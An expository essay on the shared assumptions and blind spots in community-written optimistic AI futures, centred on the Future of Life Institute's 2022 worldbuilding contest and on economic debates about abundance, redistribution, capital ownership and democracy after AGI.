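# Recurring assumptions and blind spots in community-written good AI futures

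## The contests and stories, and how to tell an assumption from a rule

Since about 2008, people who worry about the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence have also written fiction in which it turns out well. Most of it comes from a few overlapping communities: LessWrong, a discussion site about reasoning and AI risk; the Effective Altruism (EA) Forum, where people argue about how to do the most good; and the circle around the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that works on risks from AI, nuclear weapons and biotechnology. Some pieces are thousand-word stories, and others are mock histories with a timeline running to 2045 and an account of who makes decisions in China.

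The stories tend to look alike. Goods are cheap, governments have grown wiser, AI systems give sound advice, and people live a very long time, if they die at all. Animals, people who lost their livelihoods along the way, and moral traditions from outside the West appear less often. Some of this pattern probably reflects what the writers believe, but many of them were following a brief that set some of these features in advance.

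Nearly all of this writing uses the terms artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning an AI system that can do roughly the full range of human intellectual work, and alignment, meaning making an AI system pursue the goals its makers or users intend. In a typical community-written good future, AGI arrives, somebody manages to align or at least contain it, and the story is mostly about how people live afterwards.

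### From "Letter from Utopia" to the writing contests

The philosopher Nick Bostrom published "Letter from Utopia" in 2008. It is written as a letter from a possible future self of the reader, who has a far longer life, a stronger mind and deeper pleasures. The sender tries to describe that life and begs the reader to help bring it about. The letter contains almost nothing about governments or economies. That winter Eliezer Yudkowsky, who went on to found LessWrong, wrote a series of posts and some fiction on "fun theory", his term for the question of what would make a very good future worth living in, given how dull most literary utopias sound. In his story "Failed Utopia #4-2" (2009), a superintelligent AI gives people something close to what they would want, and the result is disastrous, though rather pleasant.

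Later contests in these communities produced plenty of fiction but hardly any good AI futures. The $10,000 first prize in the EA Forum's 2021 creative writing contest went to "The Unweaving of a Beautiful Thing", in which a witch tries to trap Death in a spell. The AI Fables contest of 2023 was about AI and drew between 33 and 40 submissions, but none of its four prize-winning stories depicts AI going well, and neither does an honourable mention, "This is What Kills Us". Going by the winners' descriptions, one is about whether anybody can justify trusting a golem, one about decisions that look sensible individually but end in calamity, one about the gap between different levels of intelligence, and one about misreading what goes on inside an AI system.

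FLI has mostly issued warnings too. Its *Superintelligence Imagined* (2024) was a contest for creative work on the risks of superintelligence and drew more than 180 submissions. The 2022 worldbuilding contest was instead about good futures. In *FLI June 2022 Newsletter*, Jones (2022) announced its winners and a sequel, a competition for television pilots set in a future that most people would like to live in and could plausibly reach. The worldbuilding contest is the best documented source of community-written good futures, because well over a hundred teams answered the same questions under the same constraints.

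### What the Future of Life Institute asked for

Worldbuilding means constructing a coherent and fairly detailed fictional world, as novelists and film studios do to give their stories a backdrop. In FLI's *Anthony Aguirre and Anna Yelizarova on FLI’s Worldbuilding Contest* (2022), Aguirre, one of the organisers, gave the example of Star Wars, where faster-than-light travel is easy but robots never get much past human level, and a viewer would notice if either changed. FLI wanted entrants to apply the same consistency to the real world. An entry, or worldbuild, had to be plausible, consistent, and aspirational, meaning a place people would want to live in, but it did not have to be the most likely outcome.

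By the count in Future of Life Institute's *Worldbuilding competition*, 144 teams entered, made up of 352 people from 44 countries, and 20 worlds became finalists. The Millennium Project, a futures research group whose own entry shared fourth place, put registrations at about 500. If each registration was a team, some seven in ten never finished, which is easy to believe given the amount of work. A complete entry had four parts:

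- a timeline from 2022 to 2045, with two events and one figure (a change in GDP, say) for every year;
- two stories of 750 to 1,000 words, each following one person through a day in 2045;
- answers to 14 prompts;
- an original picture, video, piece of music or other work that was not text.

In its announcement on the EA Forum in January 2022, the Future of Life Institute also fixed seven facts about the future world for everybody. These are the ground rules:

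1. The year is 2045.
2. AGI has existed for at least five years.
3. Technology is advancing rapidly, and AI is transforming one sector after another.
4. The US, the EU and China keep up a steady but uneasy balance of power.
5. India, Africa and South America are rising fast as major players.
6. There are still challenges, but there have been no major wars or other global catastrophes.
7. The world is not dystopian, and the future looks bright.

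For the second rule, Anna Yelizarova, the other organiser on the podcast, defined AGI as AI that is at least as good as a human at every task, which is somewhat stricter than the usual definition.

The 14 prompts, in shortened form, were these:

1. How has AGI stayed safe and controlled so far?
2. Is there one dominant AI system, or a few, or many of similar capability?
3. How did the world avoid major AI arms races and wars?
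4. Who holds national decision-making power in the US, the EU and China, and has AI changed that?
5. Is global wealth more or less unequal than in 2022, by how much, and why?
6. What major problem has AI solved, and how?
7. What new social institution has played an important role?
8. What new technology other than AI has played an important role?
9. What changes in the way countries govern emerging technologies have played an important role?
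10. How did AI transform one sector of the entrant's choice?
11. What is the life expectancy of the richest 1% and of the poorest 20%, and why has it changed?
12. Which human rights does the US respect better than in 2022, and which worse?
13. The same for a second country of the entrant's choice.
14. What is a notable trend in how people find fulfilment?

Each answer had to stay under 250 words, except the fourth, which could run to 500. That gave an entrant at most about 3,750 words for the prompts, plus 2,000 for the stories. Most of the text in a worldbuild is policy exposition rather than fiction.

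FLI explained in a note added to the announcement that the ground rules were meant to push entrants toward the hard part, which was how the world gets through the arrival of AGI without power upsets, wars or catastrophes. Aguirre described the rules as deliberately conservative. AI was to be the one big change, with geopolitics staying roughly the same, and he admitted to "a little bit of tension" between a technology that can replace nearly all human labour and a world that still looks familiar. Entrants had to resolve this tension. Several forum readers thought nobody could do so plausibly, and that dispute matters for explaining why the stories resemble each other.

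It also gave four reasons for funding optimism. It wanted people to think about the future more positively. It wanted ideas for its own policy work, since a worldbuilding event in 2019 had already led to several of its projects. It hoped to find collaborators outside its existing network, especially creative people. And it wanted better messages, because vivid warnings without any hope can turn an audience against a technology entirely. Aguirre compared a society that only imagines catastrophes to a parent who only thinks about the terrible things that might happen to the children. Yelizarova argued, more practically, that a detailed good future is harder to invent than a bad one, because the inventor has to solve problems that a dystopia can leave unsolved.

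The second of those aims, finding policies to borrow, probably shaped FLI's prompts, which asked about institutions, treaties and regulation.

### The eight winning worlds

An individual could win $20,000 for first place, $10,000 for second, $2,000 for third or $1,000 for fourth, and teams could win more. There was a single first prize, along with two seconds, five thirds and ten fourths. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute (FLI) gave each of the top eight worlds an episode of a podcast series, *Imagine a World*, hosted by Guillaume Riesen. FLI's trailer calls them "the eight winning entries", though the fourth-place entries also won prizes.

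Mako Yass of Auckland, New Zealand, who has a background in programming and analytic philosophy, won first prize with *To Light*. FLI's *What if some people could live forever?* (2023) describes Yass's 2045 as having a free pill that ends most disease, a kind of mind uploading, and almost perfectly equal shares of wealth. Humanity gets there safely by testing AI systems to expose their real intentions before releasing them.

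*Peace Through Prophecy*, the subject of FLI's *What if new governance mechanisms helped us coordinate?* (2023), won a second prize for Jackson Wagner, Diana Gurvich and Holly Oatley. Wagner explained its logic in his EA Forum guide to the finalists. Governments adopt prediction markets (where people bet on what will happen, and the odds serve as a forecast) and liquid democracy (where voters can lend their vote to someone they trust). These governments become competent, rivals copy them to grow as fast, and the improved civilisation can then coordinate on alignment.

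The other second prize went to *Core Central*, by Jessica Bland, John Burden, Beba Cibralic, Lara Mani, Catherine Richards, Clarissa Rios Rojas and Henry Shevlin, researchers from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) and Centre for the Future of Intelligence. CSER's *FLI Worldbuilding Contest* (2022) calls the world Meraki. A supercomputer under Antarctica directs a web of regional AI systems that administer much of human society, while friendly "Avatars" deal with the public.

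*Crossing Points* comes from five people living in the UK: Elaine Czech, Vanessa Hanschke and Tashi Namgyal of the University of Bristol, Susan Lechelt of the University of Edinburgh, and the civil servant Nicol Ogston. AGIs in their world are huge, expensive and rare. The team was more interested in how simpler tools affect people the designers forgot, such as an Indonesian grandfather whose health software cannot follow his dialect.

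Conrad Whitaker, Tracey Kamande and Dexter Findley all lived in Kenya when they wrote *Digital Nations*, the subject of FLI's *What if we had digital nations untethered to geography?* In the 2045 they imagine, political communities without territory are replacing today's states.

*AI for the People* is by Chi Rainer Bornfree, Micah White and J.R. Harris. Wagner called the entry an activist, leftist vision, and it includes government by sortition (choosing officials by lot). FLI's *What if AI enabled us to communicate with animals?* (2023) takes its title from the team's best-known idea.

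Michael Vassar, a former president of the Singularity Institute (an early AI safety organisation), made *Hall of Mirrors* with Matija Franklin and Bryce Hidysmith. In its world, AGI exists but has almost no practical effect, while narrow AI (systems built for particular tasks) has changed everything. FLI's *What if narrow AI fractured our shared reality?* (2023) describes the resulting society, in which medicine and therapy are much better but people live in separate media bubbles and cannot agree on what is real.

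In *Computing Counsel*, an arms race between advertisers and ad filters ends the internet as people now know it, and AI advisers gradually become beings people can have real relationships with. FLI's *What if AI advisors helped us make better decisions?* (2023) lists the team as Mark L, a machine learning expert; Patrick B, a mechanical engineer; and Natalia C, a biological anthropologist.

The show notes to the Future of Life Institute (FLI) episode *What if we designed and built AI in an inclusive way?* (2023) give *Crossing Points* second place, but it almost certainly came third. Riesen introduces it as "a third place winner" in FLI's transcript of the episode, and FLI had announced only two second prizes, which went to *Peace Through Prophecy* and *Core Central*. The other third-place winners were *Digital Nations*, *AI for the People*, *Hall of Mirrors* and *Computing Counsel*. One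 first, two seconds and five thirds make eight, the number of worlds in the series.

### David Wood's entry

Summaries and interviews lose much of a worldbuild's detail, so it helps to have one in the author's own words. The futurist David Wood posted his stories and answers on his blog a month after the deadline, in *A day in the life of Asimov, 2045* (2022). His entry is not among the eight.

The Asimov of the title is a young man halfway through a morning of compulsory training with an AI tutor. Everyone over ten attends 72 days a year, and people who skip it or do badly lose privileges, which means slower travel and slightly duller food. In the afternoon he practises lighting a fire with twigs, in case the AGI ever stops working. His partner Angela, who is 85 and rejuvenated, proposes that they have a baby using an artificial womb. The companion story follows Patricia on her 115th birthday.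 She plays golf on fairways that change shape, and at a virtual concert before her evening party she meets a simulation of her husband, who died in 2003. She feels joy, fear and "even a little disgust", and Wood ends the story before she has decided what to say to him.

In the answers, AGI stayed safe because frightened governments, including bitter enemies, adopted "Singularity Principles" for developing technology responsibly. Separate companies' systems gradually blurred into one, until people just spoke of "the AGI". An agreement on global monitoring by narrow AI keeps weapons of mass destruction in check. Wood wrote that demonstrations of trustworthy software overcame public distrust of the surveillance in stages.

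Wood had himself put forward the Singularity Principles in a book the year before the contest, so his future is partly one in which the world takes his advice. That alone would make him a poor stand-in for 144 teams. He is useful as an example because the reasoning, and the places where it gives out, are there to inspect. (He counts 13 questions where the announcement has 14, though his first seven match the first seven on FLI's list in subject and order.)

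### Rule, prompt or choice

An assumption is something a story takes for granted even though the outcome depends on it. A blind spot is something the story leaves out even though it matters to whether the future is good and the author was free to address it. Both definitions depend on what the author could have done, so we learn little about contestants from anything the contest rules required.

Three questions apply to any feature of a contest entry: did a ground rule impose it, did a prompt invite it, and was the author free to do otherwise?

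If a ground rule required a feature, its presence in an entry is evidence only about FLI. Prompts are harder to interpret because some were neutral and others presupposed that AGI had stayed under control, that AI had solved a major problem, or that some new institution had mattered. An entrant who expected AI to solve no major problem had no natural way to answer the sixth prompt. Among the neutral prompts, the one on wealth allowed for more inequality or less, and in the two on human rights FLI explicitly asked what had got worse. A prompt therefore explains why a subject comes up, but the answer can still be the author's own. For example, every complete entry gives a life expectancy for the rich and the poor because FLI asked for it, but having people live forever was an author's choice.

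Judging by the prizes, authors had quite a lot of freedom even under the seventh rule, against dystopia, which looks the most confining. *Hall of Mirrors* came third with a world of lasting inequality, eroding states and a population that cannot tell a human stranger from an artificial one. The rules alone therefore don't explain why an author left out everything unpleasant.

The sixth ground rule required all eight worlds to avoid major wars, so counting the peaceful worlds would be pointless. Authors could still choose how much lesser conflict to include, and the fourth rule required the great powers to be uneasy with each other. Authors also had to explain the peace in response to the third prompt, and the explanation was up to them. Any assumption here will be in that explanation. Wood's 2020s include a cyber war between Iran and Israel, an exchange of missiles between the two Koreas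 and a cyber battle over Taiwan. These near misses frighten a new generation of leaders into accepting the monitoring agreement. The leaders draw the right lesson from their scares and stick to it, but Wood offered little reason to expect that of them.

Animals and the moral status of AI systems are the opposite case, because none of the seven rules covers them and none of the 14 prompts mentions them. (A being has moral status if its interests count for its own sake.) The prompts on rights refer to the UN declaration, which is about humans, and the first prompt treats AGI as a hazard to keep under control, so if anything FLI pointed entrants away from asking whether an AI could be wronged. Entrants were still free to raise either subject. Wood included the end of animal slaughter in his answer on climate change, and the *AI for the People* team made conversation with animals a central part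 of their world. An entry that mentions neither subject has a blind spot in the sense defined above.

It is less clear what an omission shows about the author. Each answer was limited to 250 words and had to address the judges' question, so a person who cared a great deal about animals might still have written about something else. The two stories are better evidence because the rules fixed only their year, length and one-day format. If the stories in many entries left out the same topic, that would be hard to explain by lack of space.

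Wood's first story also shows how briefly an assumption can be stated. Asimov reflects that the AGI, "that vast digital brain", has no consciousness, and the story moves on without giving any grounds for this. But the AGI attends to humans every day of the year, and if it were conscious, a reader might want to know what it thought of the arrangement.

The first two questions mostly don't apply to Bostrom's letter, Yudkowsky's posts and other fiction from outside the contest. No one required Bostrom to assume a balance of power, and whatever those pieces take for granted comes from the author.

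The counts across the eight worlds, here and in later sections, are this report's own tallies from the interviews and published entries, and they deserve some suspicion. The eight are under 6% of the 144 entries, and FLI's judges chose them, so a feature common to all eight may reflect the judges' preferences as much as the entrants' beliefs. The interviews also took place a year after the worlds were written. One member of the *Crossing Points* team supported the point about expensive AGI by citing the training cost of ChatGPT, which did not exist when the team wrote its entry. Czech said that new kinds of meat would not cause a mass change in how people think about animals, but she was answering a question from Riesen. Her remark shows what she thought in 2023 and does not establish that the entry addressed the subject.

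## Material abundance and how it is shared

FLI's ground rules did not require goods to be cheap in 2045, and the fifth prompt let entrants say that wealth had become more unequal. Entrants therefore mostly chose for themselves how to describe who gets the proceeds of AI. They usually describe a world where machines make nearly everything at almost no cost and nobody goes without.

Abundance means that most material goods and services cost very little to produce. It does not necessarily end poverty, because a person with no income cannot pay even a low price. Poverty could also end without wealth becoming equal, if everybody had a comfortable home and a few families owned the rest of the planet. Equality would not end scarcity either, because people with equal fortunes can still want the same lakeside house. Stories tend to treat abundance, the end of poverty, equality and the end of scarcity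 as the same thing, probably because an author with 1,000 words can show a free meal much more easily than a tax system.

### Equal shares, dividends and credit

*To Light* has the most radical arrangement. In the Future of Life Institute's *Imagine* interview about that world, Yass discussed "cosmic endowment shares", which give every human an equal portion of humanity's future resources. He did not claim to know how this would work, and called it a tricky topic that people need to settle very soon. Riesen said that many of the worlds had some form of universal basic income, a regular cash payment from the state to everyone, whether or not they work. Yass's version goes further because it changes who owns the machines and the land, which a basic income leaves with their current owners.

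Yass hoped that a fresh start and the best possible financial advice for everyone would keep things fair indefinitely. He also thought redistribution might have to continue for philosophical reasons, and left the question open.

Wood's entry reaches a similar outcome more slowly. Factories that assemble goods atom by atom become commercially viable in the early 2030s, and each generation of them helps to build a better one. South Korea starts a trial of a nationwide basic income in 2024, the first of many "universal citizens' dividends". The proportion of working-age Americans who neither have a job nor want one rises from 38% in 2024 to 58% in 2033 and 96% in 2040. By the late 2030s most people have stopped looking for paid work and live contentedly on the dividend from automated production.

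He did not assume that the money would spread by itself. Inequality grows through his 2020s because the best product takes the whole market, automation pushes down pay and so shifts income to the owners of capital, very few companies own the important platforms, and firms exploit tax loopholes. The trend reverses in the 2030s because of "better politics". Governments work together on the loopholes, and more voters see the merits of redistribution as fewer of them have jobs.

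This is a better answer than most utopias give, since Wood names the forces against him. But he relies heavily on "better politics", which explains why voters would want the money but not why the owners, who by then collect most of the income and hardly need anyone's labour, would fail to stop them.

*Core Central*, written by a Cambridge team, gives the AI much of the job of sharing wealth. In the Future of Life Institute's *Imagine* interview about it, John Burden described a system that keeps nudging the world toward less inequality, sometimes through steps that are unpopular at first. Riesen said that questions of justice remain "thorny" in that world despite its economic progress.

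In *Hall of Mirrors*, goods are cheap but wealth is unequally shared. Travel costs little, energy is practically free, and food reaches people wherever they choose to live, yet most of the population owes more than it owns. This majority "continues to be allocated credit as a matter of economic policy", in a line from the entry that Riesen quoted in the Future of Life Institute's *Imagine* interview. Vassar explained that a small number of companies keep the physical economy running, while the vast majority of supposed economic activity is political redistribution, and the money goes to people who bother to fight for it.

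In Vassar's scenario, the dollar more or less collapses in the 2030s, and cryptocurrency makes fortunes impossible to trace. Kidnapping gangs end up with some of the best records of who is rich, and startups buy these records to find investors. This is a joke, but it rests on a real problem, because governments cannot tax fortunes they cannot find. Vassar thought there was a more than 70% chance that his system would fall apart before reaching this point, though he thought it might last a good while if it got there.

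### What cheap production cannot supply

The reasoning behind the happier worlds has three premises:

1. AI makes goods and services very cheap to produce.
2. The things people want are things that production can supply.
3. The owners of the machines share the output, or somebody makes them share it.

If all three hold, everybody has plenty.

Even the cheap goods are not certain. In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (2025), the Oxford economist Carvalho cites a growth model in which AI automates the production of ideas and income per person becomes infinite in finite time. He then explores a future with no takeoff, where output might shrink dramatically, partly because people competing with AI put less effort into learning skills. He calls this a tail risk, meaning an unlikely but very bad outcome.

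Even if goods become cheap, some of what people want can't be manufactured. A positional good is one that people value because others lack it, such as first place in a race or the best address in town. A factory could make ten million identical gold medals, but then a medal would no longer mark a winner. Lower costs don't help because the buyer wants a place in a ranking, and one person can move up only if someone else moves down.

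Other goods are scarce because there is only one of them. In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, an essay from the end of 2025 about ownership after full automation, Trammell and Patel imagine quadrillionaires bidding up the price of the world's most beautiful beach. If every bidder's income rises tenfold, the price probably rises about tenfold too, and the same person gets the beach. Equal incomes might change who gets it, but everybody else still goes without it.

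Countries also have rankings, and even if these are arbitrary, no AI can put every country at the top. Burden expected that citizens of historically powerful nations might resent losing their place in "some arbitrary hierarchy" as the *Core Central* system brought states together.

Wood dealt with this by changing what people want. Nobody in his 2045 can outperform an AI, so people try to beat their own past results or have friendly contests with acquaintances. Patricia and her golfing partners switch off their exoskeletons to keep the game interesting. In Vassar's future, people still want to be popular, but less than people do now, because an AI will always like them. Vassar conceded that AI systems are not fully satisfying companions.

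How much positional goods matter depends on how much of life is a contest. Vassar thought that prominent people live in a fiercely zero-sum world, where every gain is somebody else's loss, and that most people do not. If he is right, positional goods are a fairly small problem for the second premise. Many people can also win at something because there are many separate contests, such as the championships at different golf clubs. Positional goods do refute the claim that nothing will be scarce, but a world where they are scarce could still have no poverty.

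### A transfer of 1%

The third premise looks easy to satisfy at first. Suppose an economy produces 100 units a year and pays 60% of them as wages. AI then raises output to 1,000 units a year, while labour's share falls to 5%.

| | Before AI | After AI | After AI, with a transfer of 1% of output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total output | 100 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Workers' income | 60 | 50 | 60 |
| Owners' income | 40 | 950 | 940 |

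Workers as a group lose a sixth of their income in an economy that has become ten times as rich. A transfer of 10 units makes up the whole loss, and the owners still have more than 23 times what they started with. (The totals hide the particular people who lose everything on the way.)

The numbers are invented, but they show why an author might treat sharing as a detail. They also show that the amount to be redistributed depends heavily on the goal. Restoring workers' old income takes 1% of output, while restoring their old 60% share takes 550 units, or 55% of output and over half of what the owners receive. Relieving poverty in a world like this is much cheaper than achieving equality, so a story that only mentions "a basic income" leaves open what sort of society it describes.

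Labour's share of income has never collapsed like this. Trammell and Patel put capital's historical share of national income in developed countries at 20 to 40%, with the rest going to workers. The usual explanation is that production needs both machines and people. A third hammer adds little when you have two hands, so as hammers pile up, each one earns its owner less and hands become more valuable. Trammell and Patel cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which found that capital is not a good substitute for labour, at least in the US. They therefore think the economist Thomas Piketty was wrong to claim that the capital of the rich tended to pile up without limit in the past. But once robots can swing the hammers, a shortage of hands no longer limits what each hammer earns, and the owners' share of income climbs toward 100%.

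Trammell and Patel expect that if some important work still needs people, demand for those people could soar and labour's share of income could rise rather than fall. This is a problem for the stories, because the more completely AI replaces human work, the cheaper goods become and the less reason anyone has to pay a human. So the worlds with the cheapest goods most need somebody to share them out.

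Ownership also starts out very uneven. Economists measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everybody has the same amount and 1 when one person has everything. Trammell and Patel put the US coefficient at 0.42 for income before redistribution and 0.75 for wealth, and about a quarter of Americans have no wealth or are in debt. They suggest that after full automation, the coefficient for income might settle at around 0.95 even if everyone saved at the same rate and earned the same returns. The highest income coefficient on record for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

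### Who can make the owners pay

If 1% is enough to make up the loss, the difficulty is finding someone who can insist on it.

Drago, in *The Intelligence Curse*, argued that AGI resembles coal or oil more than the plough or the steam engine. In his view, only very wealthy actors can develop it, and a few of them, mainly the AI labs, would control it. He has since replaced the essay with a longer series of the same name (2025). The name refers to the resource curse: states with plenty of oil or minerals tend to neglect their citizens because their revenue comes from those resources rather than from taxing people's work.

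In the series, AI puts every powerful actor in the position of an oil state, and governments and firms lose their reason to invest in ordinary people. Companies freeze entry-level hiring, then lay off people at higher and higher levels. Since nobody can rise through work any more, whoever has power at that stage may keep it permanently.

Carvalho makes a similar case from history, arguing that advanced economies built welfare states to stave off socialist revolution after industrialisation had disrupted older ways of life. When production and military strength no longer depend on a country's population, its elites have an incentive to undo reforms such as public education and no incentive to support a basic income. The owners in the table could give up 10 of their 950 units and barely notice, but being able to share doesn't give them a motive to do it. A strike that would have stopped almost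 all production in the old economy would hardly slow it in the new one.

Trammell and Ho (2026), in *Controlling the capital after AGI*, think this may be too fatalistic. Nearly every developed country already makes large payments to people whose labour it values little, including the destitute, the disabled and above all the elderly. When one rich citizen cheats on his taxes, the other rich citizens in effect organise against him, because their taxes pay for the courts that make him comply. Trammell and Ho see no fundamental reason why this arrangement could not continue when most people are unproductive.

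Pensioners are a good counterexample to the claim that nobody supports people who produce nothing. They are weaker evidence about a society where almost everyone produces nothing, because today's pensioners worked for decades and most people who vote for pensions expect to draw one. Oil wealth is a closer comparison, and it sometimes benefits the public. Alaska's sovereign wealth fund pays dividends to residents, and Norway's helps pay for public services. But both places had elected governments before the oil money arrived, so their experience suggests that a working democracy can survive a windfall but is little evidence about whether one can be created afterwards.

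The low price of the transfer also means that a fairly weak motive would be enough, such as a mild preference for not living among desperate people. Trammell and Ho describe a version of this in which robot-owners make annual payments to the rest of the population only because each of them expects it of the others. As far as they know, nobody proposes relying on such an arrangement. But an author who has the owners share without giving a reason is relying on something very similar.

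### Owning the machines

Much of the recent economic work is about giving people something firmer than a promise. Trammell and Ho rank the main proposals by how much control of capital they give to citizens, from the least to the most:

| Arrangement | What a citizen receives | How the citizen can influence the machines |
|---|---|---|
| Philanthropy | Gifts from the owners | Not at all |
| Universal basic income | Cash from the state | By voting for politicians who tax and regulate firms |
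| Sovereign wealth fund | Dividends from capital that the state owns | Through the state, which also votes as a shareholder |
| Universal basic capital | Shares or other assets of their own | By voting as a shareholder |
| Basic capital with kill switches | Assets, plus a device that can shut them down | By switching the machines off, much as workers strike |

Trammell and Ho admit that the last of these sounds cartoonish and would be very dangerous if done badly, but they include it to show what direct control would look like. They also ask why a state should hand out capital when people could buy shares with their basic income, and give three possible reasons. People might save too little, out of habits they formed when they could rely on wages. Wide ownership might protect everyone, including people who would never have bought shares themselves, from the political power of the very rich.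 A large fund can also make investments that are closed to small savers.

*To Light* comes closest to universal basic capital. Wood's dividend could be a basic income or the payout from a public fund, depending on who owns the automated factories. The people in *Hall of Mirrors* are in a weaker position than either, because they receive credit and are already in debt.

In Wood's story about Asimov, poor trainees get duller food as punishment. Wood treats this lightly, but it is a small example of depending on a provider, who can presumably also take the food away.

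Equal shares of capital don't stay equal. Trammell and Patel were not writing about *To Light*, but they considered Yass's remedy of excellent financial advice for all and found that it fails. As long as some people save more than others, the savers keep getting further ahead, even if the best AI advisers make everybody's investment decisions. Suppose two people start with equal shares that earn 10% a year, and one reinvests four-fifths of the income while the other reinvests one-fifth. After 50 years the saver has about 17 times as much as the spender, and after a century about 300 times.

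Large wars and spendthrift heirs have broken up great fortunes in the past. FLI's rules excluded such wars, and people who live indefinitely may never leave anything to an heir. Where people still inherit, Trammell expects family dynasties to matter far more after automation, according to the summary of his interview in Forethought's *Will automation cause runaway inequality?* (2026). The gap between savers and spenders is not necessarily unfair, since the spenders got to enjoy their money. Yass spoke of the world staying "fair", and someone could reasonably call an unequal outcome fair if it came from an equal start and free choices. But in that case the nearly perfect equality he describes in 2045 would not last, and wealth would be distributed quite differently by 2145.

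Trammell and Patel propose a steeply progressive worldwide tax on capital, unless the rich become far more generous than they have ever been. In Wood's future, governments close loopholes together, which is at least a step in that direction.

A purely national scheme, such as an American citizens' dividend, would leave out most of the world. Poor countries have tended to grow faster than rich ones for about 75 years, because they could import equipment and know-how and put under-used workers to better use. Full automation would remove that advantage, and Trammell and Patel expect countries' relative incomes to stay roughly in proportion to the capital they start with. Some places with the right natural resources might still catch up. But FLI required every entrant to describe a world where AGI has existed for at least five years and India, Africa and South America are rising fast, and if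 this economics is right, those two rules are hard to satisfy together. Yass's shares would help people in poor countries because they go to every human.

Two replies to the essay questioned how the debate was going. Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, examined the claims that labour's share will fall to zero and that only a global tax can prevent extreme inequality. He wrote that he kept losing track of the argument because it involved so many separate questions: how easily machines replace workers, how quickly equipment wears out, who ultimately pays a tax, and whether countries can coordinate. These details could change the result. If robots wear out fast, for example, their owners must spend much of their income replacing them. The blogger Zvi, in *Dos Capital*, complained that people who argue about the economics of AI often leave key assumptions unstated, and that some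 of these are absurd. Most of the schemes in the table rely on the assumption that legal title to a share or a factory will still be honoured after AGI arrives.

Wood himself has since become much more worried about the owners. In *The Oligarch Control Problem*, a set of bullet points from December 2025, Wood (2025) still expected AI to be able to produce more than enough for everyone, but he feared that a small number of people would control systems close to AGI and would not share what they made. He did not trust rival oligarchs to keep each other in check, because each would have reason to fear an attack, especially if the next advance might give one of them a brief lead. He did not think moral persuasion would work either, since even owners who weren't particularly bad people would be under pressure from their situation. In a race like that, even 1% of output could seem too much to give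 away if an owner expects a rival to spend the same 1% on getting ahead.

He concluded that people must use their leverage well before AGI exists, because they will have none afterwards. In a post that August, he had also argued that AI "only modestly more capable" than today's could bring abundance if people used it wisely. On that view, the world could have the cheap goods without creating such powerful owners.

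Wood's contest entry leaves little time to secure redistribution, by the standard of his own warning. Inequality starts to fall only in the 2030s, and the last well-known sceptic accepts in 2036 that AGI has arrived. Voters therefore have a few years at most to win the argument for redistribution while the owners still need them. After that, the dividend has to survive repeated elections in a country where 96% of working-age people have no job and so cannot strike.

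## Liberal democracy as the expected form of government

Wood's dividend depends on voters, and by 2041 everyone on Earth lives in what his timeline counts as a full democracy. FLI's ground rules fixed a balance of power between the US, the EU and China, but they didn't require universal democracy, and entrants could have left all three governments as they were in 2022.

A liberal democracy combines contested elections with individual rights. Elections are contested if opponents can organise, campaign and win, and if incumbents who lose leave office. Rights such as free speech and a fair trial limit what the winners can do to everyone else. A place can have one without the other. Hong Kong under British rule had independent courts and a lively press, but its residents never chose the governor.

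In some stories, democracies make decisions differently, for example by letting traders forecast a law's effects. In others, smaller communities or nations without land replace the nation state. These ideas sound democratic, and most were meant to be, but a few work without elections, and none protects individual rights by itself.

### Sixteen democracies become ninety

In Wood's timeline, the G7 becomes the D16 in 2023, a group of sixteen leading democracies that commit to free elections, the rule of law, and independent courts, universities and media. Wood meant the group to grow, and to act where a veto would block the United Nations. It becomes the D40 in 2030, when Russia joins, and the D90 in 2034. By then the members use sanctions to shut down any group, inside or outside the D90, that tries to get around their rules for safe technology.

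He tracks the result with the share of the world's population living in "full democracies", as rated by the Economist. The share rises from 6.4% in 2023 to 9.2% in 2027, 35.7% in 2032 and 100.0% in 2041. This forecast requires more than everybody being able to vote. The Economist Intelligence Unit (EIU), the magazine's research arm, scores countries from 0 to 10 on elections, civil liberties, participation, political culture and how well the government functions. A full democracy needs a score above 8, and the US has fallen short since 2016.

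Between 2027 and 2032, the timeline adds more than a quarter of humanity, or over two billion people, to the population living in liberal democracies. China cannot be part of this increase, because Wood has it holding out until the mid-2030s. The US, Russia and Brazil together have less than a tenth of the world's population. So India almost certainly has to become a liberal democracy in those five years, but the timeline has no entry about India.

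The scenario has at least a sentence on political change in other countries. Popular opposition brings down Russia's president in 2026, and North Korea's regime changes after the missile exchange of 2027. The US adopts ranked-choice voting, in which voters rank the candidates. If nobody has a majority of first choices, officials eliminate the last-placed candidate, transfer those ballots to each voter's next choice, and repeat until somebody has a majority. People can then support a new party without wasting their vote, and in 2032 the US elects a president from outside the two main parties. Australia is a discouraging precedent, because it has elected its lower house by a similar method since 1918 and the same two blocs have still supplied its governments.

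Wood's world shows less of the liberal half of liberal democracy. People have more choice about families, bodies and ways of life, but they also live with pervasive surveillance and compulsory lessons. The government slows down people's travel if they do badly in class, which would probably count against it in a rating of civil liberties.

### Betting on laws, lending votes and drawing lots

*Peace Through Prophecy* keeps elections but changes what happens after them. In the Future of Life Institute's *Imagine A World* interview, Wagner explained prediction markets with the example of a share that pays $1 if a candidate wins. If the share costs 40 cents, the price implies a 40% chance of winning. Someone who thinks the chance is 60% expects to gain 20 cents a share, so they buy, which pushes the price up.

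Wagner's United States uses prediction markets to pass laws, a system the economist Robin Hanson named futarchy. Citizens still elect representatives. Congress maintains a weighted index of measures such as life expectancy, social trust and GDP, but no longer votes on most laws. Traders bet on how a proposed law would change the index, and the law passes automatically if the forecast is positive and the law is easy to understand and respects rights.

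The usual design runs two markets at once, one forecasting the index if the law passes and the other if it fails. The organisers refund all bets in the market that turns out not to apply. If the prices imply an index of 104 with the law and 101 without it, the law passes.

Riesen asked why a crowd should be right about something like economic policy, where the bettors might only be averaging their opinions. Wagner replied that people without a firm view tend to stay out, while someone who has built a model and trusts it can bet a lot. This reply is reasonable about accuracy but less convincing about democracy, because the size of a bet depends on wealth as well as confidence. Others can profit by betting against a billionaire who tries to buy a law, but only if they have enough money to move the price back. They might not have enough in the very unequal economies that Trammell and Patel describe.

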